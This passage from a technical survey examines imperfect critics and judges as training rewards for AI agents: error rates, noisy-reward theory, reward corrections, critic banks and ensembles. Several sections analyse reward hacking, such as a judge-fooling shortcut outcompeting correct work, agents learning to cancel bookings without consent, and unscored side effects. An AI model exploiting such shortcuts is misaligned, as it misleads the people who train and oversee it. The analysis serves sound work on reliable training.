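The larger problem is that the judge is inaccurate with either version of the rubric. It misses eight of the ten successes with both, and with the rewritten rubric only two of the eight attempts it accepts are real successes. The judge is the same 7-billion-parameter model that runs the agent, so a stronger judge might benefit more. The selection rule may also be at fault, because it uses plain agreement and only 4 of the 26 validation trajectories were successes. A rubric that rejected all 26 would have scored 84.6 per cent, above the chosen rubric's 76.9 per cent. Selecting by balanced accuracy would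 remove this advantage of rejecting everything.

### What a hundred labelled trajectories can establish

Training systems often use a judge's score in more than one way. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to find unfamiliar tools and use several in parallel. Rules or a language model score the agent's final answer. That score forms part of the reward for the whole trajectory and also multiplies the reward for planning. If a wrong answer passes, the agent is therefore rewarded for both the answer and the plan behind it.

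Suppose a developer checks such a judge on 100 gold trajectories (ones with trusted labels), and the judge agrees with 95 of the labels. Allowing for chance, its true agreement on similar trajectories is probably between about 89 and 98 per cent. This result is enough to rule out a badly broken prompt or a judge that guesses.

The check gives much less information about false passes. If the 100 trajectories are all reference solutions, it measures only recall, and a judge that accepts everything would get a perfect score. If 80 are successes and 20 are failures, all five disagreements could be false passes, which would make the false-pass rate 25 per cent, with a plausible range from about 11 to 47 per cent. Even if the judge rejected all 20 failures, its true false-pass rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

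The sample also has to cover different kinds of work. Yue and colleagues draw their training tasks from four datasets, which include calls to web services and longer research questions. An even split would leave 25 trajectories per dataset, perhaps five of them failures. A judge could then show good overall agreement and still accept most failed research answers.

A developer needs nearly 400 failed attempts to measure a false-pass rate of about 10 per cent to within three points either way. Collecting them takes about 430 attempts on tasks where nine out of ten attempts fail, but almost 4,000 where only one in ten fails. If the main concern is the quality of filtered training data, the developer can use fewer labels by checking a random sample of the attempts that the critic accepted. For the example judge with a precision of 25 per cent, 100 such labels would estimate that precision to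 within about nine points, which is easily enough to show that most of the accepted attempts had failed. To estimate how many successes the judge had rejected, the developer would also need labels for some of the rejected attempts.

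## What random critic errors do to training

The judge from the earlier example accepts 90 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures. It is a poor filter on hard tasks, where three-quarters of the attempts it accepts have failed. It can still work as a training reward, because group-relative training compares attempts at the same task, and correct attempts only need a higher average reward than incorrect ones.

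### The learning signal

Let $r$ be the true-pass rate (the recall used above) and $f$ the false-pass rate. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability $r$ and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is $r$. An incorrect attempt earns $f$ on average. The learning signal is the difference:

$$J = r - f$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index (J). It is 1 for a perfect critic, 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect work equally often, and negative for one that accepts incorrect work more often. For the example judge, J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

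If a share $p$ of attempts succeed, the mean reward is $f + pJ$. Subtracting this mean from each reward leaves correct attempts with $(1-p)J$ on average and incorrect ones with $-pJ$. A perfect critic would leave them with $1-p$ and $-p$, so the errors multiply both values by $J$. When 10 per cent of attempts succeed, the values are +0.54 and −0.06 for the example judge and +0.90 and −0.10 for a perfect critic.

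Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal but not its direction. In groups of eight, the average gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect attempts on this task is about 2.3 with a perfect critic and about 1.1 with the example judge. In any one group, the judge may reward a failure and reject the only success, so the signal appears only on average over many groups.

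### Competing solution types

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether critic errors only slow training or also change its final outcome. In their model, an agent's possible answers to a task fall into a few recurring solution types, some correct and some incorrect. As in natural selection, training makes types with above-average rewards more common and the others rarer.

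With one correct and one incorrect type, the probability $b$ of an incorrect attempt changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction. When J is above zero, incorrect attempts die out. When J is zero, they neither grow nor shrink on average, and when it is below zero, they take over.

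Rad and colleagues estimate that a critic with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. Their formulas predict a longer delay near the end of training. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth multiplies the total number of steps by about ten with a perfect critic, but by about a hundred if the critic makes any false fails.

The prediction that noise affects only speed depends on two conditions. The agent must sometimes succeed at the start, because training can't make a solution type more common if the agent never produces it. Training must also leave out the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. With the penalty, the agent settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a smaller J makes the final agent worse as well as slowing training.

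### Experiments around J = 0

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, without the drift penalty. They ran the real tests on each program and reversed some of the results at random to produce chosen error rates. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved on its first attempt after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8 per cent.

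| J | False-pass rate (%) | False-fail rate (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |

The direction of learning changed where the model predicted it would. All the noisy runs were still behind when the experiment stopped, so it doesn't show that noisy training would eventually catch up, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge.

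The two critics with a J of 0.3 also led to different results. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but under those formulas the critic without false fails should have done better, and it did worse. More likely, frequent false passes weaken the signal early in training. If the model had a 12.8 per cent chance of solving each problem, the average gap in advantage in groups of eight would be about a quarter larger with the critic that makes only false fails.

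### Equal error rates with different effects

Random errors can also affect a whole group of attempts at once or each attempt separately. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. In one version, they reversed all the results in a group with a probability of 10 per cent. In another, they did this separately for each attempt. J was 0.8 in both versions, but the final validation score was 0.883 with group errors and 0.863 with separate errors, compared with 0.884 without errors.

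Reversing all the rewards in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens 10 per cent of the time, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the original. Errors made separately on each attempt distort the comparison within the group. In the rebooking example, a single false pass got the same advantage as the correct attempt and reduced the correct attempt's advantage. The version with separate errors was run only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

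Models also vary in how much noise they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for a fixed share of mathematics questions. With 40 per cent reversed, which gives a J of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, although J was 0.4. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that a training run will succeed.

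Almost all of this evidence comes from single answers to mathematics or programming problems. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured how critic errors affect the training of agents on long tasks, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

### Correcting the reward

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods meant to remove the effect of a critic's errors when the developer knows its error rates.

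The backward correction recovers the true reward on average. If the true reward is $R$, which is 1 for correct work and 0 otherwise, the observed reward averages $f + JR$. Solving for $R$ gives the corrected reward:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\text{observed reward} - f}{J}$$

For the example judge, an accepted attempt gets a reward of (1 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 1.17, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.3)/0.6 = −0.5. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for correct work and 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0 for incorrect work.

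The corrected rewards are right on average, but they vary more than the uncorrected ones, and the variation grows as J shrinks. If a critic accepted 40 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, the corrected reward would be 7 for an accepted attempt and −3 for a rejected one. The method also requires knowing both error rates.

The forward correction requires only the false-fail rate, $1 - r$. An accepted attempt gets a weight equal to this rate, and a rejected one gets the rate minus 1. For the example judge, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. Correct attempts average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and incorrect ones average 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6, which is −J. On average, training lowers the probability of incorrect attempts and doesn't directly change that of correct ones, which gain the probability that incorrect ones lose. The two weights always differ by 1, so a small J doesn't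 inflate them.

### Estimating false fails through appeals

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-fail rate during training. Their main critic is a program that compares a mathematical answer with the reference and often rejects correct answers written in another form. A small language model rechecks a random sample of the rejected answers.

Suppose the program accepts 600 answers and rejects 400. The model rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and overturns six of those decisions. At that rate, about 60 of the 400 rejections would be false fails, so the estimated false-fail rate is 60/(600 + 60), or about 9 per cent.

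This estimate assumes that nearly all accepted answers are correct, which is reasonable for many mathematics checkers but not for the example judge. On the hard tasks described earlier, the judge accepted 360 attempts, most of them failures, and rejected ten successes. Even if the model reviewing the appeals made no mistakes, the estimate would be 10/370, or about 3 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

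### Normalisation removes a constant correction

In standard GRPO, neither correction has any real effect if the developer applies it to the rewards before normalisation. Take a group of eight with two accepted attempts:

| Reward for accepted / rejected attempts | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected: 1 / 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| Backward: 1.17 / −0.5 | −0.08 | 0.722 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
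| Forward: 0.1 / −0.9 | −0.65 | 0.433 | +1.73 / −0.58 |

Both corrections only shift or stretch the original rewards. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch.

Cai and colleagues point this out and use the corrected values in place of the normalised advantages. For the backward correction, they subtract the average of the other attempts in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they subtract nothing, which changes training in ways that have little to do with the critic's errors. When the judge rejects all eight attempts, for instance, each one gets −0.9, whereas normalised advantages would all be zero.

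Even then, the corrections don't change the average direction of an idealised update. Random errors only shrink this update by a factor of J, and the backward correction restores its size. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect on average. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. The choice of constants can still matter in practice, because real updates involve small groups, caps and a drift penalty.

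Cai and colleagues do report gains. The table shows the average share of problems solved on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Program alone (%) | Program with appeals (%) | Appeals and forward correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

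In the middle column, successful appeals changed the rewards directly, and three of the four models got worse, possibly because the small model also approved wrong answers. This is some evidence against the view that the gains come from correcting false fails. The forward correction uses the same appeals but also drops group normalisation, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

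In another experiment, the critic accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 5 or 45 per cent of correct ones, depending on their format. J was therefore positive for both formats, at 0.75 and 0.35. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, while training with the corrections raised it to over 31. The corrections can thus help even when error rates vary somewhat, but the drop without them contradicts the simple prediction that training improves a model whenever J is positive.

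### A shortcut that the judge accepts 95 per cent of the time

The model of competing solution types and both corrections assume that a critic's chance of error depends only on whether the work is correct, so every kind of failure is equally likely to pass. This is rarely true of real critics. For example, a judge may usually catch a missing booking but often accept a false confirmation.

Suppose one shortcut accounts for 5 per cent of the agent's failures, and the example judge accepts it 95 per cent of the time. If the judge accepts 26.6 per cent of the other failures, its overall false-pass rate is still 30 per cent and J is still 0.6, but the shortcut receives an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for correct work. On a task with a 10 per cent success rate, subtracting the mean reward leaves +0.54 for correct work, +0.59 for the shortcut and −0.09 for other failures.

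In the model of competing types, the shortcut eventually displaces correct work, though this may take a long time if the agent rarely tries the shortcut. J is also a poor early warning, because it stays positive until the shortcut makes up about 93 per cent of all failures, assuming the judge's treatment of each type doesn't change. Egashira and colleagues planted such faults in a critic and likewise found that its initial error rates did not predict how training would end.

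Corrections based on average error rates still leave the shortcut ranked above correct work. With the backward correction, the shortcut earns about 1.08 on average, compared with 1 for correct work. With the forward correction, the averages are +0.05 and 0. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against a false pass that an agent can learn to trigger.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if a critic accepts all correct work and some incorrect work, no monitor can detect the false passes from the attempts and verdicts alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted attempt were correct. Detecting false passes requires separate information about correctness, such as human labels.

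But a small labelled sample can easily miss the shortcut. If a developer checks 20 failed attempts, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them uses it. If one does, it adds only one false pass to the five or so the developer would expect anyway. Even a precise average error rate is therefore not enough to certify a critic for training. The developer also needs to know whether any kind of failure passes more often than correct work.

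## Separate critics for separate facets

A single judge that scores a whole rebooking may let a friendly, confident message make up for the missing consent. A developer can instead give each facet its own critic. One program compares the final booking with the right one, another checks whether the passenger agreed before the cancellation, and a language model compares the final message with the airline's refund rules. Each critic needs only the evidence for its own question, and the developer can measure and repair it separately. The developer also has to decide how to combine the critics' results, which affects what the agent learns.

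### A language model that proposes and programs that check

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a bank of critics for planning problems, called LLM-Modulo. They were responding to the weak results of models at the time. In their tests, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal, and GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions to a graph-colouring problem than at finding them. The trained verifiers described earlier show that language models can learn to check some kinds of work, but LLM-Modulo doesn't depend on that ability.

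The language model drafts a plan, and hard critics check questions that have a definite answer, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes and whether the plan stays within budget. Hard critics are programs and must be sound, meaning that they never accept a plan that violates the requirement they check. Soft critics, which can be language models, evaluate matters such as style or the user's preferences. A controller combines all the objections into one prompt, and the language model tries again. The loop ends when all the critics accept the plan or after a fixed number of rounds.

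In early experiments, this loop solved 82 per cent of problems in Blocks World, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks, within 15 rounds, and 70 per cent of problems in a logistics domain. When the researchers disguised the blocks problems by renaming the actions and objects, the loop solved only about 10 per cent, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on four scheduling tasks with up to ten rounds:

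| Task | GPT-4o alone (%) | GPT-4o with critics (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trip Planning | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting Planning | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Calendar Scheduling | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The critics used the benchmarks' own evaluation code, so the models got feedback from the program that later graded them. The models also had up to ten attempts instead of one. The results therefore show how well these models could repair a plan with nearly ideal feedback, which few real tasks provide. Detailed feedback helped on the calendar tasks, where GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when the critics reported only that a time didn't work. Reporting just the first error worked about as well as reporting all of them.

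### What LLM-Modulo guarantees

LLM-Modulo guarantees that every plan the hard critics accept meets the requirements they check, but not that the language model will ever propose such a plan. The guarantee holds only if the critics' code is correct, their description of the domain matches reality and the system never returns a plan they rejected.

The guarantee doesn't cover drafts delivered only because the rounds ran out. In a travel-planning study, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo delivered a plan for all 180 requests, but only 20.6 per cent of the plans met every constraint, compared with 4.4 per cent without critics. Most of the delivered plans were presumably the last drafts after ten rounds.

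The guarantee also covers only the requirements that have a critic. When the same study removed groups of critics from a loop with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the number of fully correct plans out of 180 fell from nine to five with only the common-sense critics, three with only the critics for explicit constraints such as the budget, and two with only the format check. In the other study's meeting-planning task, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critics check only the format and conflicts of time and place, so a plan to meet a single friend could pass.

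For the rebooking, a program can soundly compare two database entries and check that a message from the passenger came before the cancellation. But deciding whether the message expressed consent usually takes a language model, which may be wrong, so the rules facet would have no full guarantee.

Some early systems used language models as their only critics. In *N-Critics* (2023), by Mousavi and colleagues, an ensemble of models criticises an answer, and the model that wrote it then revises it. Without a sound critic, such a loop may improve answers but can't guarantee anything about them.

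### Specialised checkers as part of a reward

LLM-Modulo doesn't change the model's weights. To train a model with a bank of critics, a developer has to turn the critics' results into a reward. The main experiments on doing this involve single answers in mathematics, programming, translation and chat, so they offer only indirect evidence about agents that work over many steps.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system called RewardAgent around an existing reward model, a network that learned from human preferences to score answers. Such models tend to favour long, well-written answers and miss factual errors. RewardAgent adds two checkers and a router, a language model that reads the instruction and decides which checkers it needs. The factuality checker finds the claims on which two answers differ, gathers evidence about them and scores both answers. The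 instruction checker extracts requirements such as a word limit, writes a Python test for each one and runs it. A final component, the judger, adds everything up:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{pref}} + \sum_{i \in A} w_i\, a_i$$

Here $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the set of checkers the router selected, and $a_i$ is the score from checker $i$. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ and all the weights $w_i$ to 1.

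RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini picked the better of two answers 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for the reward model alone. The table shows the effect of replacing a checker with a plain score from the same language model. The first two benchmarks depend mainly on factual correctness, and the third on following instructions.

| Version | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | IFBench (%) |
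|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAgent | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Plain score instead of factuality checker | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Plain score instead of instruction checker | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Plain scores instead of both | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| RewardAgent with ideal routing | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

Each checker helped mainly with its own facet. Most of the improvement came from how the checkers gather evidence, since adding a second model's opinion to the reward model helped much less. The last row shows how much routing errors lowered the results, and the drop was far larger with a weaker language model. When Llama3-8B ran the router and the factuality checker, ideal routing would have raised the JudgeBench result from 52.9 to 73.1 per cent.

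Peng and colleagues also used the Llama version to choose training examples for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered 54.8 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly before this training and 55.3 per cent after it. When the reward model alone chose the examples, the trained model scored 51.6 per cent, so the checkers mostly prevented a loss of factual accuracy.

In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided the reward further. Four specialist evaluators examine the efficiency and variety of the answers, the quality of the reasoning, robustness to altered data, and trends in the rewards, and a central component combines their signals. The core of the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy, similarity to a reference answer, format and orderly steps, minus a penalty for repetition.

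Yang and colleagues trained a model with only half a billion parameters. It solved 19.6 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K after ordinary GRPO training, 22.2 per cent with two evaluators and 29.9 per cent with all four. But the untrained model scored 0.08 per cent, which suggests it rarely gave answers in the required form, so some of these gains may come from learning the format. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the reasoning score was 0.659 with ordinary training, but 0.423 with two evaluators and 0.610 with four. The experiment therefore doesn't support their claim of a broad improvement in reasoning.

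### A test sets the range and a model ranks within it

Rule-based tests tend to reject right answers, while reward models tend to accept wrong ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared several such tests and models on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically. One test accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68.4 per cent of the right ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 91.7 per cent of the right answers but also 46.4 per cent of the wrong ones.

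Their method, HERO, lets the test decide the range of the reward and the reward model decide the position within it. Let $u$ be the reward model's score after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 among the answers in the group that got the same test verdict. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the test rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the test accepts it} \end{cases}$$

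With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers get a reward between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore always gets a lower reward than an accepted one, whatever scores the reward model gives them.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after training on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The second column shows the average over four benchmarks of that kind, and the third shows results on 250 problems whose answers are hard to check, graded by GPT-4o.

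| Reward in training | Easily checked problems (%) | Hard-to-check problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Test alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, test weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sum, the best of three the researchers tried, hardly improved on the test alone. HERO gained more from ranking the answers that failed the test than from ranking those that passed. When every answer in a group fails, HERO can still rank the ones that came closest above the rest.

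In such a group the reward model alone determines the advantages, however narrow the range is, as Agent-RRM's score does when every answer is wrong. HERO also can't correct the test's false fails in a mixed group, where a correct answer that the test rejects still gets at most 0.05. When trained on problems where earlier solutions had failed the test, HERO scored 56.8 per cent on the easily checked benchmarks, compared with 55.1 per cent for the reward model alone and 47.4 per cent for the test alone.

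HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a factor that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues report that this raised the result from 60.8 to 62.0 per cent. Normalisation in standard GRPO cancels such a factor, so the gain must come from a different normalisation or from chance.

### Choosing or writing a critic for each query

RewardAgent's router chooses between two checkers that its designers built in advance. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model add critics during training. For each query, the language model first decides whether the library contains a suitable critic. If not, it either finds a specialised reward model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and writes the code to run it, or writes a checking program itself. For a mathematics problem, the program might extract the final answer and compare it with the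 reference. RLAR inspects each new critic before adding it to the library.

Feng and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. The table shows average scores over all the benchmarks.

| Reward in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best of four existing reward models | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Fixed reward for each type of task, chosen by people | 33.6 | 44.4 |
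| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

RLAR did slightly better than using GPT-5 as the judge and used about a fifth as many paid tokens, because a program or small reward model can score many answers once GPT-5 has set it up. Some of RLAR's advantage over the reward models came from answer format. Training with three of those models led Qwen to put its GSM8K answers in the format another dataset required, and its GSM8K score fell to zero. The fixed rewards also made Llama worse than before training, even though they included exact checks of mathematics and code, so the training setup may have been unstable. If it was, leads of one or two points are weak evidence.

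A separate experiment tested the choice of critic on its own. For each of about 400 comparisons, a language model picked one of 50 reward models from their descriptions. When GPT-5.1 made the choice, the selected reward model was right 90.4 per cent of the time. The best single reward model was right 87.2 per cent of the time, or on about 13 fewer comparisons, and a randomly chosen one 78.4 per cent. Averaging the scores of all 50 gave the right answer only 51.5 per cent of the time, so combining critics this way can be much less accurate than selecting one for each comparison.

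The method relies on the descriptions that developers publish with their models. Feng and colleagues warn that these may be out of date, and that someone could write a misleading one to get a model selected.

### Four ways to combine facets

Using a separate critic for each facet still leaves the developer with several scores. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of GRPO and its extensions, points out that combining them into a weighted sum requires people to set the weights by hand, and that the scores may push the agent in conflicting directions.

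For example, the developer might give the booking a weight of 0.5, the rules 0.2, truthfulness 0.2 and tone 0.1, with each critic returning 1 or 0. The weighted sum works as it does for a rubric. A gate applies the all-or-nothing rule only to the essential facets, which here are the booking, the rules and truthfulness. An attempt that passes all three gets its weighted sum.

| Attempt | Weighted sum | Gate |
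|---|---|---|
| Correct in every respect | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct but curt | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right booking, but the agent cancelled before asking | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right booking, but a false promise about the refund | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong flight, otherwise correct | 0.5 | 0 |

An airline would probably consider breaking a rule a serious fault and curtness a minor one. The weighted sum scores the rule-breaking attempt only 0.1 below the curt one, whereas the gate separates them clearly.

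Strict priority ranks attempts by the most important facet and uses the next one only to break ties. The order matters a lot. If the booking comes first, the attempt without consent ranks above one that followed the rules but booked the wrong flight. If the rules and truthfulness come first, an agent that does nothing ranks above one that books the right flight but misstates the refund date. HERO applies strict priority to two critics, with the test first. *CONCUR* (2026) applies a priority order to every pair of answers in a group, and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a priority order to decide which specialised model the trained model should imitate.

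Routing selects which critics to use for a given task. If a passenger only asks about baggage fees, the booking critic isn't needed. If several critics apply, the developer still needs one of the other rules to combine them. In group-relative training, the same critics should score every attempt at a task. Otherwise, differences in reward may come from the critics instead of the agent's work.

### Trading one facet for another

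As with a rubric, a weighted sum lets the agent make up for a failure on one facet by doing better on another. Suppose that asking for consent sometimes uses up the turns the agent needs to book the new flight. Asking earns 0.2 for following the rules, and a correct booking earns 0.5. The agent then gets a higher average reward by not asking if skipping the question raises its chance of a correct booking by more than 0.2/0.5, or 40 percentage points.

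The trade can occur even when the best attempt follows every rule. Suppose a group of eight has one perfect attempt, one that makes the right booking without consent, and six whose only error is the wrong flight. Under the weighted sum, the perfect attempt gets an advantage of +2.22, the one without consent gets +1.11, and the other six get −0.55 each, so training reinforces cancelling without consent. If the perfect attempt is replaced by a seventh with the wrong flight, the one without consent gets +2.65. Under the gate, it gets −0.38 in the first group and 0 in the second.

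Changing the weights may have less effect than the developer expects, because one reward may be much easier to earn than another. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates the weight needed in a simple case where an agent can earn either a primary or an auxiliary reward but not both. If the agent succeeds at the primary task half as often as at the auxiliary one, the primary reward needs about twice the weight before GRPO favours it. If it succeeds 30 per cent as often, the primary reward needs about 3.9 times the weight.

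*GDPO* (2026) reports a similar problem in training a mathematics model to give correct answers within a length limit, where staying short was the easier goal. The share of overlong answers clearly increased only when the researchers cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.25, and even then not on every benchmark. They also tried gating the easier facet by giving the length reward only for correct answers. With standard GRPO, this relaxed the limit without a meaningful gain in accuracy.

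*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a weighted sum is also sensitive to scale. If one critic's scores run from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, equal weights give the first far more influence. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. This removes differences of scale, but it gives more influence to facets on which attempts rarely differ. If four of eight attempts book the right flight and only one is curt, tone has 30 per cent as much influence as the booking after normalisation, although its weight is 20 per cent of the booking's.

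### What a gate costs

A gate makes rewards rare. If 30 per cent of attempts book the right flight, 50 per cent follow the rules and 80 per cent are truthful, and the three outcomes are independent, only 12 per cent pass all three checks. About 36 per cent of groups of eight attempts then contain no success and provide no training signal. With the booking check alone, the share would be about 6 per cent.

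A softer gate can keep some of the signal. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), which trains a model to answer search queries, combines the essential facets with a smoothed geometric mean and the less important ones with an ordinary weighted mean. A single low score pulls a geometric mean down sharply. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.67 but a geometric mean of about 0.22. An attempt that fails one essential facet therefore gets a low reward, but it can still rank above one that fails them all. HERO's ranking of rejected attempts serves a similar purpose.

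A gate also gives every critic a veto. Suppose the consent critic looks for the word "yes" and rejects a passenger who writes "go ahead, please". The gate gives this correct attempt 0, while the weighted sum gives it 0.8. If the critic is broken and rejects every attempt, the gate stops all learning. Under the weighted sum, the critic lowers every reward by the same 0.2, which doesn't affect the advantages. The agent can still learn the other facets, but it learns nothing about consent, and the developer may not notice.

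As with an all-or-nothing rubric, small errors compound. Suppose each of the three essential critics accepts 90 per cent of good work and 30 per cent of bad work on its own facet, independently of the others. The gate then accepts about 73 per cent of attempts that are good on all three facets and 24 per cent of those that fail on exactly one. The learning signal, which is the gap between these two rates, is 0.49, compared with 0.6 for a single critic with the same error rates. The gate is much better at rejecting attempts that fail on all three facets, accepting fewer than 3 per cent of them.

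### A facet that nobody listed

None of these rules can score a facet that has no critic. The example's four weights don't cover side effects. If the booking critic looks only at the passenger's new reservation, an agent that also cancels a companion's ticket can get the full reward of 1.0 under both the weighted sum and the gate. Adding more critics for the listed facets wouldn't help.

Kambhampati and colleagues found that a language model, with light human supervision, could list the kinds of critics a travel plan needs. Such a list is a useful start, but it may miss faults that only appear when an agent attempts the task. Broad checks, such as comparing the entire database with its target state, depend less on predicting specific faults and would catch the companion's ticket.

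## Several critics voting on the same question

A developer who doesn't want to rely on one critic can ask several critics the same question and pool their answers. Such a panel differs from a bank of critics, in which each critic checks a different facet. Pooling can cancel out the critics' mistakes only if they make different ones.

If three judges each accept 90 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, and they err independently, a majority vote accepts 97 per cent of successes and 22 per cent of failures. With nine such judges, it accepts over 99 per cent of successes and about 10 per cent of failures. On tasks where one attempt in ten succeeds, precision rises from 25 per cent with one judge to 33 per cent with three and 53 per cent with nine. Requiring all three judges to agree raises precision to 75 per cent, but the panel then accepts only 73 per cent of successes.

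By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Both conditions can fail. If one judge accepts 30 per cent of failures, a panel of nine judges that always make the same mistakes also accepts 30 per cent. Voting makes the problem worse when a particular shortcut fools each judge more than half the time. If it fools each judge 95 per cent of the time, a majority of three independent judges accepts it more than 99 per cent of the time.

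### Mean, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

When critics return scores instead of verdicts, the developer needs a rule for pooling them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three. If critic $i$ of $k$ gives an attempt the score $R_i$, the rules are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i$$

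$$R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

The last rule subtracts a multiple λ of the variance, so an attempt loses reward when the critics disagree about it. Suppose three critics give one rebooking attempt the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all give another attempt 0.5:

| Pooling rule | Scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | Scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
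|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus variance (λ = 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 |

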